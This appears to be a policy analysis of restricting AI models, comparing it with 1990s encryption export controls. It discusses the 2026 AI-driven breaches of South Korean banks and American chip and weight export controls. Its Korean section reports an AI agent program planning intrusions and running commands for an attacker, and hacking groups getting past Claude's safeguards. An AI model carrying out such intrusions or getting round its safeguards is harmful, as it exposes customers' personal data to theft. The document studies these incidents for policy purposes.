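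The National Research Council did not think the delay justified keeping the policy unchanged. Its full study, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), recommended that the government promote the widespread use of encryption, because businesses and citizens needed it to protect their own information. In late 1996 the government moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, and in January 2000 it let companies export most of it after a technical review.

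### FREAK and Logjam

Under the export controls, web servers supported weak "export-grade" keys so that they could communicate with the browsers American companies were allowed to sell abroad. Many servers and browsers still contained that code 15 years after the controls ended, although hardly anyone used it intentionally.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Someone who could interfere with a connection, for example on a café's Wi-Fi, could trick a vulnerable browser and server into using a 512-bit RSA key. That was the export limit for RSA keys, which need many more bits than the 40-bit kind for the same strength. Breaking one took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept the same weak key for a long time, so an attacker could break it once and then read many customers' passwords. About 37% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates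 were vulnerable at the time of the announcement.

Two months later, researchers announced Logjam, an attack on Diffie-Hellman, which two computers use to agree on a secret key. The export version relied on a 512-bit prime number, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of calculations for that number, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. This made about 7% of the million most popular websites vulnerable.

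Nobody knows how many criminals used either attack before companies fixed their software. Customers of ordinary websites, many of them American, were at risk long after the controls had stopped serving any purpose. A ban on models could also cause delayed harm. If a programmer had to check code with a weaker model, the flaws it missed might remain in the software for years after the ban ended.

### Whether code is speech

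Two lawsuits tested whether the American government could require a licence to publish encryption code. In one, Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The rules were a prior restraint, meaning that speakers needed permission in advance. The court withdrew the decision in September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The 1999 decision is therefore not a binding precedent.

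The second case was brought by Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on a website for students. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". The court did not strike down the export rules. It said that judges should also consider what a program can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. It then sent the case back to a lower court because the rules had changed. The decision binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

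Model weights may get less protection than source code. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) compare them to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers read and discuss source code, but they don't discuss the individual parameters of a model, which can number in the trillions. Mark and Scher say that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code in Bernstein's case. The withdrawn opinion left that question open, because Snuffle was in source code, but their comparison is reasonable without that reading. They want the government to be able to restrict dangerous models, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for such limits.

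A court could still decide that weights are expressive, because researchers publish and study them. Even then, a judge following *Junger* would consider what the model can do, and the government has a stronger reason to regulate a model that can break into networks than a program that keeps email private. Papers and training code have a better claim to protection, as Mark and Scher accept. The government might therefore be able to stop an American developer from posting a model's weights but not from explaining how it trained them.

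### Would weights be easier to control?

Strong encryption was hard to control partly because people in many countries could write the software from published mathematics, but few people can make a model like Kimi K3.

| | PGP in the 1990s | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could make something equally good | A skilled programmer | An AI company with a large computing budget | A handful of companies |
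| Size | Fits on a floppy disk | 13.5 GB at 4 bits | 1,561 GB |
| Hardware to run it | An ordinary computer | A gaming computer | At least six large accelerators |

Training an AI model takes a lot of computing power, and a few countries have most of it. Gomes cites 2025 figures from the research group Epoch AI, which show that the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. Schneier and colleagues found 374 companies and other organisations outside the United States that supplied encryption, and a determined customer could replace one with another at little loss. The strongest open-weight models come from far fewer developers. If those developers stopped publishing, volunteers in a country like Tanzania would not have the computing power to train a new model comparable to Kimi.

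Weights are also much larger than an encryption program, so nobody could export them in a book, as people did with printed source code. A page of 3,000 characters holds about 1,500 bytes if each byte takes two characters, so Kimi K3 would fill about a billion pages. This matters little in practice, because someone can carry the file abroad on a hard disk.

Hardware requirements restrict the use of the largest models much more than they ever restricted encryption, but this barrier is getting weaker for smaller models. Gomes points to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which were released in February 2026 with compressed versions and instructions for running them on one's own machine. A person in a country with a ban could keep such a model as easily as a French citizen could keep PGP.

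These differences make control before publication more promising for weights than it was for encryption, but only China could impose it on Chinese models. In the 1990s the United States had power over the companies that made most of the world's software, and its controls still only delayed the spread of encryption.

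## Criminals: the 2026 breaches of South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into 16 South Korean financial companies, and regulators suspect that AI agents carried out much of the hacking. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes servers that one attacker used to steal data. The attacker ran ARTEX, a free Chinese program for testing network security, mainly on a DeepSeek model. A ban on Chinese models would probably not have stopped the thefts, because the attacker seems to have rented DeepSeek through a reseller and also had at least one American model available.

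### What the attackers took

*AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that regulators had counted about 100,000 exposed personal records by 14 October. The victims were four banks, four savings banks and eight other firms, including lenders and cryptocurrency businesses. The records contained names, contact details and resident registration numbers (South Korea's national identity numbers). Regulators found no evidence that anyone had taken account or card numbers. Four days earlier, BleepingComputer had reported that the attacks exposed credit card information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). The regulators' later finding is probably more reliable, though companies were still checking their systems.

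Two companies account for about two thirds of the people affected. Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000 and Shinhan Bank 25,000. KB Kookmin Bank reported only 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). Shinhan's data included customers' incomes and loan limits, which would help a fraudster pose as a lender.

*Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker entered one bank through a service that brokers use to check the progress of loans, and another through a system that supports employees' mobile work. The attacker did not need to break into the banks' core systems. Regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130 of them, such as missing updates and no round-the-clock monitoring.

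### How much the AI contributed

ARTEX is an agent program that relies on a separate language model. The user sets a target, and ARTEX passes information about it to the model, which plans a way in and runs commands (오, 2026, *금융권 해킹 '아르텍스' 뜯어보니…딥시크 연동 확인*). ARTEX added support for DeepSeek in September, weeks before the attacks. According to *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (정, 2026), users can also connect it to Claude or GPT and change its tools and workflow.

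Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team that investigated the attacks, considers the attacker relatively unskilled. When asked what AI had enabled the attacker to do, he replied, "All of it" (Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). The AI tools found and exploited weaknesses in websites, which used to take specialist knowledge. Meyers also said the attacks succeeded because the systems had poor security.

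"All of it" may overstate the model's part. Free programs that look for common website flaws existed long before language models, and nobody has tested how far the same person would have got with them. The attacker may also have had more experience than Meyers assumes. The Korean security firm Logpresso linked the suspect's account to a Chinese group that sells denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic (박, 2026, *금융권 AI 해킹, 中 조직 연루 정황…아르텍스는 개발 중단*). Still, the attacker left session histories in folders that anyone could open, which a careful professional would be unlikely to do. The model probably made a real difference, at least to how many companies one person could attack in two weeks.

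Claude's contribution is less clear. Many headlines named it because the attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets a model write code and run commands. But Claude Code can also work with other companies' models, and in some sessions the attacker connected it to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. Bot Mutiny notes that the published findings don't identify the model used in the other sessions. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that in one session the attacker asked where hackers usually sell stolen Korean data.

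Investigators have not confirmed who the attacker was. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Its researchers found a résumé request with details of a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, but the same person had first entered a birth date that would make them 19. In October police were still considering both a lone hacker and an organised group.

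### Where the model ran

Nobody has established which machines ran the DeepSeek model. CrowdStrike's researchers wrote that the attacker "likely accessed DeepSeek" through what was probably a reseller, a business that buys access to models and sells it on. The attacker therefore probably did not run a private copy on their own machine, but the reseller could have sent the requests to DeepSeek's servers, sent them to another company's, or run the weights itself.

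| Where the requests may have gone | Who could have cut them off | Effect of an American ban on hosting |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers | DeepSeek, the reseller or the Chinese government | None |
| An American host | The host, the reseller or the US government | The reseller has to find another host |
| A host in another country, or the reseller's own machines there | The host, the reseller or that country's government | None |
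| The attacker's own machine | Only police who find the machine | None |

An American ban would have mattered only in the second case, and even there the attacker might not have noticed the change. A reseller also makes it harder for the developer to stop a criminal. DeepSeek might have seen the reseller as one large account, with the attacker's requests mixed in with many other customers'. Requiring the reseller to check its customers and watch for attacks was the restriction most likely to have worked, but only a government with power over the reseller could enforce it.

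### South Korea's earlier limits on DeepSeek

In early February 2025, more than a year before the breaches, South Korea's defence, foreign and trade ministries blocked DeepSeek on their work computers because of concerns about personal data. Other agencies and some companies followed. The blocks did not stop employees from using DeepSeek on their own phones.

The country's Personal Information Protection Commission then intervened on behalf of ordinary users, and DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads of its app from 15 February while it brought its handling of personal data into line with Korean law. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open to everyone. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. New downloads resumed on 28 April, 17 months before the bank breaches.

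These measures pressured DeepSeek to change how it handled data and probably kept some government information off its servers. They did not cover the weights, so a Korean company could still run DeepSeek on its own machines. They would not have hindered someone who used the model through a reseller, whether in Guangdong or Seoul.

Another Korean rule, on network separation, may have held back the banks. It requires financial companies to keep internal systems apart from the internet, which makes it hard for them to use outside AI services. Regulators had been discussing relaxing it since June so that banks could find their own weaknesses faster. After the breaches, Lee Eog-weon, who chairs the Financial Services Commission, told parliament that there was "no choice but to use AI" against AI attacks. Separation has security benefits, and better patching might have prevented some of the breaches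 without AI, but the banks were following a rule that limited their access to AI and the attacker was not.

### Which models criminals use

Criminals use closed models as well as open ones. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED article about four other hacking groups active between May and August. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with open-weight DeepSeek models, and all four got past the safeguards. One compromised at least 15 organisations in an attack on Argentine health care. Two showed less technical skill but still broke into several targets.

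Four groups are too few to show what most criminals do, and CrowdStrike could study them only because they had left their servers open. The evidence leaves out more careful groups, which may be the ones that prefer to run models privately. Genians, a South Korean security company, found several signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, has experimented with models on its own machines.

Reports from AI companies also overrepresent closed models, because companies can monitor how customers use their hosted models but not what people do with downloaded copies. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. Alibaba could not have observed the same activity on a downloaded copy of Qwen. There is therefore no reliable figure for the share of cybercrime that involves open weights,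 and a count of published cases would probably underestimate it.

Some criminals buy a finished service and may not know which model is behind it. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold to criminals under the name WormGPT. One ran on Grok, a closed model, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. A ban on Chinese models would not have covered either of them.

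Open models matter much more for synthetic child abuse images, since anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The count depends on where its analysts looked and does not record which model made each video, but a rise that large is hard to explain by better searching alone. Offenders had gained an ability few had before, because earlier computer-generated video took skill and a lot of time.

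Hackers gain less from open models, because the best closed models still performed much better than Kimi K3 in the British and American tests. The four groups got past Claude's safeguards, and a hacker who can do that has little reason to care whether Kimi K3 is legal.

### What else the attacker could have used

Suppose South Korea had banned DeepSeek's models outright in 2025, including private use. By the obedience test, a hacker in China would have had no reason to comply, because Korean police could not arrest anyone there. A hacker in Seoul would have faced some risk, but not much more than without the ban. Police assigned 43 people to the investigation (Jhoo, 2026, *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*). They identified 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, most of which were used to hide the attacker. If a team that size struggles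 to find the hacker, an extra penalty for using a banned model would rarely apply.

DeepSeek also gave the attacker little advantage over the best substitute. GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 were already working in Claude Code, and ARTEX accepts models from several companies. Without DeepSeek, the attacker would have had to change a setting and perhaps pay more. A ban on all Chinese models would have removed GLM-5.3 as well, but not Grok, which is American.

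A criminal who wanted a particular banned model could still get it. Anyone who downloaded the weights before the ban would have a copy, and hosts in other countries could keep selling access. Criminals also steal accounts. In 2025 Microsoft named members of a network that had used customers' stolen credentials to get into its AI services and sold the access to others. Criminals could also use a permitted open model such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which a skilled group could retrain for the work.

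Withdrawing a program does little about existing copies, as ARTEX has shown since the breaches. Its developer announced on 8 October that the program would become closed source, with no further public versions or support, and its GitHub page went offline (The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026)). But the copies that people had already downloaded still work (한 (2026), *한국 금융권 해킹에 악용된 '아르텍스'···개발자, 공개·업데이트 중단*). On the day of the announcement, *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착…해커 신원 추적(종합)* (김 and 최, 2026) reported that researchers could see hundreds of servers around the world running ARTEX. Many of their owners were probably testing their own networks, which is what the program is for. A second count a few months later would show whether people stopped using it after it left GitHub.

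### Whether removal would stop casual offenders

Supporters of a ban can reply that most offenders are not this determined. An unskilled person takes what is easy to find, and may give up if the first search turns up nothing. The Korean attacker fits this description fairly well, having used a free program from GitHub and a commercial reseller and made no attempt to lock the folders. If large hosts removed dangerous models, some such attackers might never start.

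Denial-of-service attacks, the business that Logpresso linked to the Korean suspect, provide good evidence for this argument. Websites called booters carry out these attacks for customers who pay a few tens of dollars a month and need almost no skill. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police operations. After the FBI took down a group of booter sites and made arrests in December 2018, the number of attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Attacks also fell for 13 weeks after a large hacking forum closed the section where booters advertised. Takedowns of single booters had shorter effects, and well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect.

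So making a criminal tool harder to find can reduce its use, even when substitutes exist and the penalties stay the same. The effect was temporary, though, and booters are easier to disrupt than downloaded models because their customers need the website for every attack. People who rent a model, as the Korean attacker apparently did, are more like booter customers. They would lose access if their reseller closed, and some would not bother to find another.

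The benefit also depends on how much of the harm comes from casual offenders. In an invented example, 900 casual and 100 determined offenders would misuse a model, and removing it from large hosts stops half of the casual ones. Total harm falls by 45% if every offender does the same amount of harm, but by only about 4% if each determined offender does 100 times as much as a casual one.

Fake nude pictures of classmates are probably closer to the first case, because each offender usually harms a few people and many offenders have no skill. Theft from banks has been closer to the second. AI could change that by letting casual offenders do what only skilled ones could before, and the Korean breaches are a sign that this has started. Stopping casual offenders would then matter more. But hosts would have to restrict whatever tools those offenders find easiest to use, and in the Korean breaches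 these included Grok and Claude Code, which a ban on Chinese or open-weight models would not cover.

### What a possession offence adds after an arrest

A ban can help convict criminals even if it fails to deter them. Suppose police arrest a man for fraud and find Qwen, a banned model, on his laptop. Proving the fraud would take evidence from victims, messages and bank records that connect him to the money. Possession would be easier to prove, because prosecutors would only have to match the file's hash to the banned model's and show that he knew the file was there. They could use the possession charge if the fraud charge failed, or offer to drop it in return for a guilty plea to fraud. Every programmer who had kept a copy could face the same charge, so who was prosecuted would depend largely on whom the police chose to investigate.

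Britain's offence of possessing a child sexual abuse image-generator is narrow enough to avoid most of this problem. There have been no prosecutions under it yet because the government has not brought it into force.

British prosecutors can already charge people for the images themselves. Making an indecent image of a child carries up to ten years in prison, and the law covers computer-made images that look like photographs. In October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced a man to 18 years after he used AI software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images, some of them to order. The sentence also covered other crimes, including encouraging people to rape children.

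The new offence carries a maximum sentence of five years, so it would add little to a case like that. It would matter more when police find an adapted model but no images, because the owner has deleted them or has not made any yet. It would also apply to someone who builds such models and supplies them to others without keeping any images. Police could act earlier in those cases than the older law allows.

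Courts can also restrict one offender without restricting everyone else. In February 2024 a British court barred a man convicted of making indecent images of children from using AI image tools for five years without police permission. A similar order could bar a convicted fraudster from using certain models and give police a reason to check that person's devices.

None of these charges would help much with the Korean breaches. If the suspect is a Chinese citizen in China, Chinese law forbids extradition to South Korea. And if CrowdStrike is right about the reseller, the attacker may never have had a copy of DeepSeek's weights, which a possession charge would require.

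## Foreign states: export controls on AI chips and on weights

No foreign court has authority over the Chinese state, whereas a hacker in China is at least subject to Chinese law. If the United States banned Kimi K3, the Chinese army could still use it, or a stronger model that Moonshot AI never published. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) points out that developers in other countries could keep using Kimi K3 too.

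The United States can still withhold things Chinese developers need, above all advanced chips. It has also tried to control the weights of American models and to stop distillation. These measures target developers' supplies, so they don't depend on anyone in China obeying an American rule about use.

### American chip controls in December 2026

Developers train large models on thousands of accelerator chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, has restricted sales of these chips to China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a long-term tightening "in fits and starts."

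| Date | What BIS did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Began restricting advanced chips for China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, with licensing tiers for chips worldwide | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider selling China the H200, a strong but older Nvidia chip | Looser |
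| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

The January 2026 change followed an announcement by President Trump. BIS now reviews applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case if the seller meets certain security requirements (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). BIS is still likely to refuse sellers with military or intelligence customers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

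The November rule addresses a gap in the older rules, which let a Chinese company train a model on Nvidia chips without importing any, by renting time in a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

Since 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. BIS measures this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is 12 million for each data centre:

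12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Cornelißen puts the limit at about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. Such a cluster is large enough to serve a model to customers but far too small to train a leading one. The 330 B200s would be enough for five of the 64-accelerator installations that Moonshot AI recommends for Kimi K3. Meta used about 31 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, which would take 750 H100s more than four and a half years. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to train models at home and serve customers from abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

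An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites, because BIS counts linked data centres as one. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. But data centres that already had Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them, so much of the rented computing was probably still available in December.

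### Smuggled chips and the people who look for them

Chips also reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It based the estimate on press reports and other public evidence, and the wide range reflects how little is known about the smuggling.

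More recently, SemiAnalysis said that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, AIAIAI.FYI reports. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million chips. That is seven times the think tank's middle figure, which covered only one year.

Prosecutors have caught some of this trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Participants put false labels on the chips and misdescribed them in shipping papers. At roughly $30,000 per chip, that is about 5,300 chips, or 4% of the middle estimate for 2024.

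A larger case followed in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro. The prosecutors alleged that the three had used a Southeast Asian company, which bought about $2.5 billion of servers, to send many of the servers on to China. They did not charge Super Micro.

BIS has few people to check where chips end up. The same think tank noted in 2025 that the bureau had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, which includes four of the five countries in the November rule. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats also want records that would show whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore.

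The legality of renting chips was less clear. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said Moonshot AI obtained advanced chips both directly and through clusters in Thailand. Moonshot and Nvidia had not publicly answered the accusation about chips by late July. In the November rule, BIS made several assertions about whether earlier rentals of this kind were legal. Morrison Foerster calls those assertions "significant but contestable".

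Even with these leaks, chips are much easier to control than weights. A cluster of 750 H100s fills about 94 servers, which somebody has to buy, ship, install and power. Each server has to be smuggled into China separately, whereas anyone with one copy of Kimi K3 can make as many more as they like.

### How far the controls slowed Chinese developers

The best evidence that the controls work is the developers' own release schedules. Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. It expects this to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On that slower schedule, Kimi K4 would appear in mid-2027. Cornelißen reports that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but was now aiming for the end of the year, and that the release might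 slip to early 2027 or later.

These dates come from unnamed insiders, and a company that wants looser rules has a reason to exaggerate its difficulties. But if the dates are right, the delay is substantial. Suppose each Kimi model is six months behind the best American model at release, and American developers keep improving their models. Just before the next release, Kimi's users would be 12 months behind if new versions came out every six months, and 18 months behind if they came out every 12 months.

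On the opposite reading, the controls do not seem to have kept China well behind, if that was their aim. They had been in force for almost four years when Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the British AI institute had found that open models were catching up on cyber tasks.

Neither reading can settle how good Kimi K3 would have been if Moonshot could have bought as many chips as it wanted. If rented chips were as important to K3 as The Information reported, the record so far is mostly evidence about leaky controls, not tight ones. A better test should be possible after February 2027. But American developers have been shutting out distillers at about the same time, so if Kimi K4 were late, it would be unclear which of the two measures had caused the delay.

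The controls may also have unintentionally encouraged the open releases that American officials now want to restrict. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese start-ups with few chips struggle to serve their customers and train the next model at the same time. Publishing a model's weights lets other companies serve it, so the chip shortage is one of several reasons for these releases.

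In the long run, Chinese chips could make the controls less important. Sharma reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their products on the day of its release, and that DeepSeek had designed an earlier model's data format for the next generation of Chinese chips. Amodei, in his July statement for Anthropic, argues that China cannot produce enough chips to build stronger models than America's without American chips. Both could be true for several years, because chips that run a finished model well may still be too scarce to train a new one.

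### What export controls cost American suppliers

Unlike a ban on use, which limits the tools available to American buyers, an export control takes customers away from American sellers. Matteo Crosignani and fellow economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York measured the cost to sellers in a 2024 staff report by tracking the share prices, borrowing, profits and employment of American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls.

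Shares in the affected suppliers fell by about 2.5% relative to what market movements would have predicted. Each supplier lost an average of $857 million in market value, for a total of $130 billion. The suppliers' profits, bank loans and employment also fell. The study covers export controls on Chinese companies in general, so it does not isolate the effect of controls on AI chips. The fall in share prices measures the losses investors expected.

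The suppliers also over-complied, becoming more likely to end business with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. A company that has just lost one Chinese customer to a new rule may reasonably fear losing others. The economists found no sign that the suppliers had moved their supply chains back to the United States or to friendly countries.

The November rule has also brought costs. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The delayed business may come back once operators get licences, so the final loss could be much smaller. Data-centre owners outside the United States bear some of that loss.

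### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first American export control written for model weights, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. Exporters would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule also applied to foreign companies that trained such a model on American chips, according to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025).

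Few models were that large. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of text. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

That is a little over a third of the limit. Kimi K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. It uses 104 billion, so Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶, ten times as many as Meta used. The formula leaves out later stages of training, which have grown since 2024. Still, K3 might well have stayed below the limit even if Moonshot had kept it closed.

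The rule did not apply to published weights. BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. A licence requirement would also have done little to control a file that anyone could already download.

BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, reasoning that a hostile buyer would have no reason to steal a model worse than a free one. Each improvement in open models would therefore have exempted more closed models. If Moonshot had published Kimi K3 while the rule was in force, any American closed model that performed worse than K3 would have become exempt, so a Chinese developer would in effect have helped set the limit of an American export control.

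In November 2024, two months before the rule, Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on an older Llama model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. An earlier control on publishing weights might have prevented that. A similar control would achieve less now, because the army can use Chinese open models, the best of which are better than the best American ones.

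BIS stopped the rule in May 2025, before most of it had taken effect, and removed ECCN 4E091 from its regulations on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. No company ever had to apply for a licence for weights, so nobody can say how well one would have worked.

On 12 June 2026 the department used export controls to block foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Webster calls an American effort to restrict Mythos "somewhat confused". Such an order can at least take effect, because Anthropic keeps the weights on machines it controls and can refuse customers.

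### Distillation as a way around the chip shortage

A developer with too few chips can reduce the computing power it needs by distilling a closed model. At Fable's price of $50 per million output tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers would cost $500,000, a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model from scratch.

Uren reports that in July Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of building "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models on a large scale. He also said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions at the same time.

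Some American specialists doubt that distillation explains much of K3's quality. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that it could not explain away the model's performance. His opinion deserves some weight because it goes against the interest of his employer, which would benefit if the public believed that Chinese companies could only copy. The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks people overstate the effect of distillation, and that it is becoming less important as training methods change. Neither man denied that Moonshot had distilled American models, but both doubted that this was the main reason for its success.

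Amodei takes a middle position, arguing that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones but can't make them equal or better. His company, Anthropic, has an interest in the question because it is one of the companies Moonshot allegedly copied from.

A ban on using Kimi K3 would not stop Moonshot from sending questions to Fable. The companies that own the closed models can do more by detecting and closing suspicious accounts, but they need to act together. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Moonshot started distilling Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. By that account, Moonshot found a substitute, as the criminals in Korea could have done if they had lost DeepSeek. If Google's and Meta's models are somewhat worse to distill from, the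 change still leaves Moonshot worse off.

### What a ban would cost a Chinese developer

A ban on use could hurt Moonshot AI indirectly, by taking away American customers. Moonshot earns money from its own API and hopes to earn more from hosts. Sharma writes that Moonshot's paid API revenue has reportedly tripled since Kimi K3's release.

The damage to Moonshot would depend on how much of that revenue comes from Americans. Revenue has tripled since K3, so if Americans pay a third of it and a ban stops them all, Moonshot would still earn twice what it did before K3. If they pay two thirds, revenue would fall to its pre-K3 level. That would be a serious loss, but Moonshot developed K3 on about that much revenue, presumably with help from its investors.

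Hosting fees could become as important. Moonshot has asked for as much as 30% of the large cloud companies' revenue from K3, and Webster reports that Alibaba now wants a share of revenue from outside companies that run its largest Qwen 3.8 model. If American hosts sold $200 million of K3 a year (an invented figure), Moonshot would receive up to $60 million, which a ban on hosting would end. A ban on self-hosting would cost Moonshot hardly anything, since companies that run the models themselves, like Airbnb, pay no Chinese developer.

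Losing American revenue would hurt larger developers less. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to attract customers to its cloud business, and it is spending about $17 billion a year to build infrastructure for that business. Zhipu has recently raised billions of dollars by selling shares. Tighter chip controls would probably hurt both companies more than the lost revenue would.

Sharma argues that influence matters more than revenue. In the 2000s, Chinese state credit helped Ethiopia build a national telephone network with equipment from ZTE. Ethiopia expanded phone access quickly but later had to bring in a second Chinese supplier, Huawei, to recover some bargaining power. Sharma sees the same pattern in AI. A country that builds on a Chinese model can keep the weights forever, but it may come to depend on the next version and on Chinese chips and cloud services.

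An American ban on using open-weight models would not bind a ministry in Ethiopia or Malaysia, though American pressure sometimes influences foreign governments. For example, in 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day. Sharma thinks the United States would do better to offer such countries good open models of its own, with affordable computing. A ban might even weaken the American case abroad if it made American companies pay more for AI than their foreign competitors.

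### China's power to stop publication

Only the Chinese government can keep the next Chinese model from being published. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, has no doubt that it could do so, by law or by other means. Until the summer of 2026, it had allowed every major release.

Chinese officials began closed-door talks about restrictions in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part in the talks, which covered options ranging from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. RANE adds that officials discussed treating the theft or leak of Chinese model technology as an offence under the National Security Law of 2015.

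On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) published a draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list. Of these, 23 are in AI, including some related to large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, companies have to register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad or license them for use there.

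The ministry explained in a published interview with its spokesperson how the final rules would treat models that contain restricted technology.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | No control |
| The developer's API, website or app | No control |
| A small version on the user's own device | No control |
| Weights that a developer newly publishes | Automatic licence |
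| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installation on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

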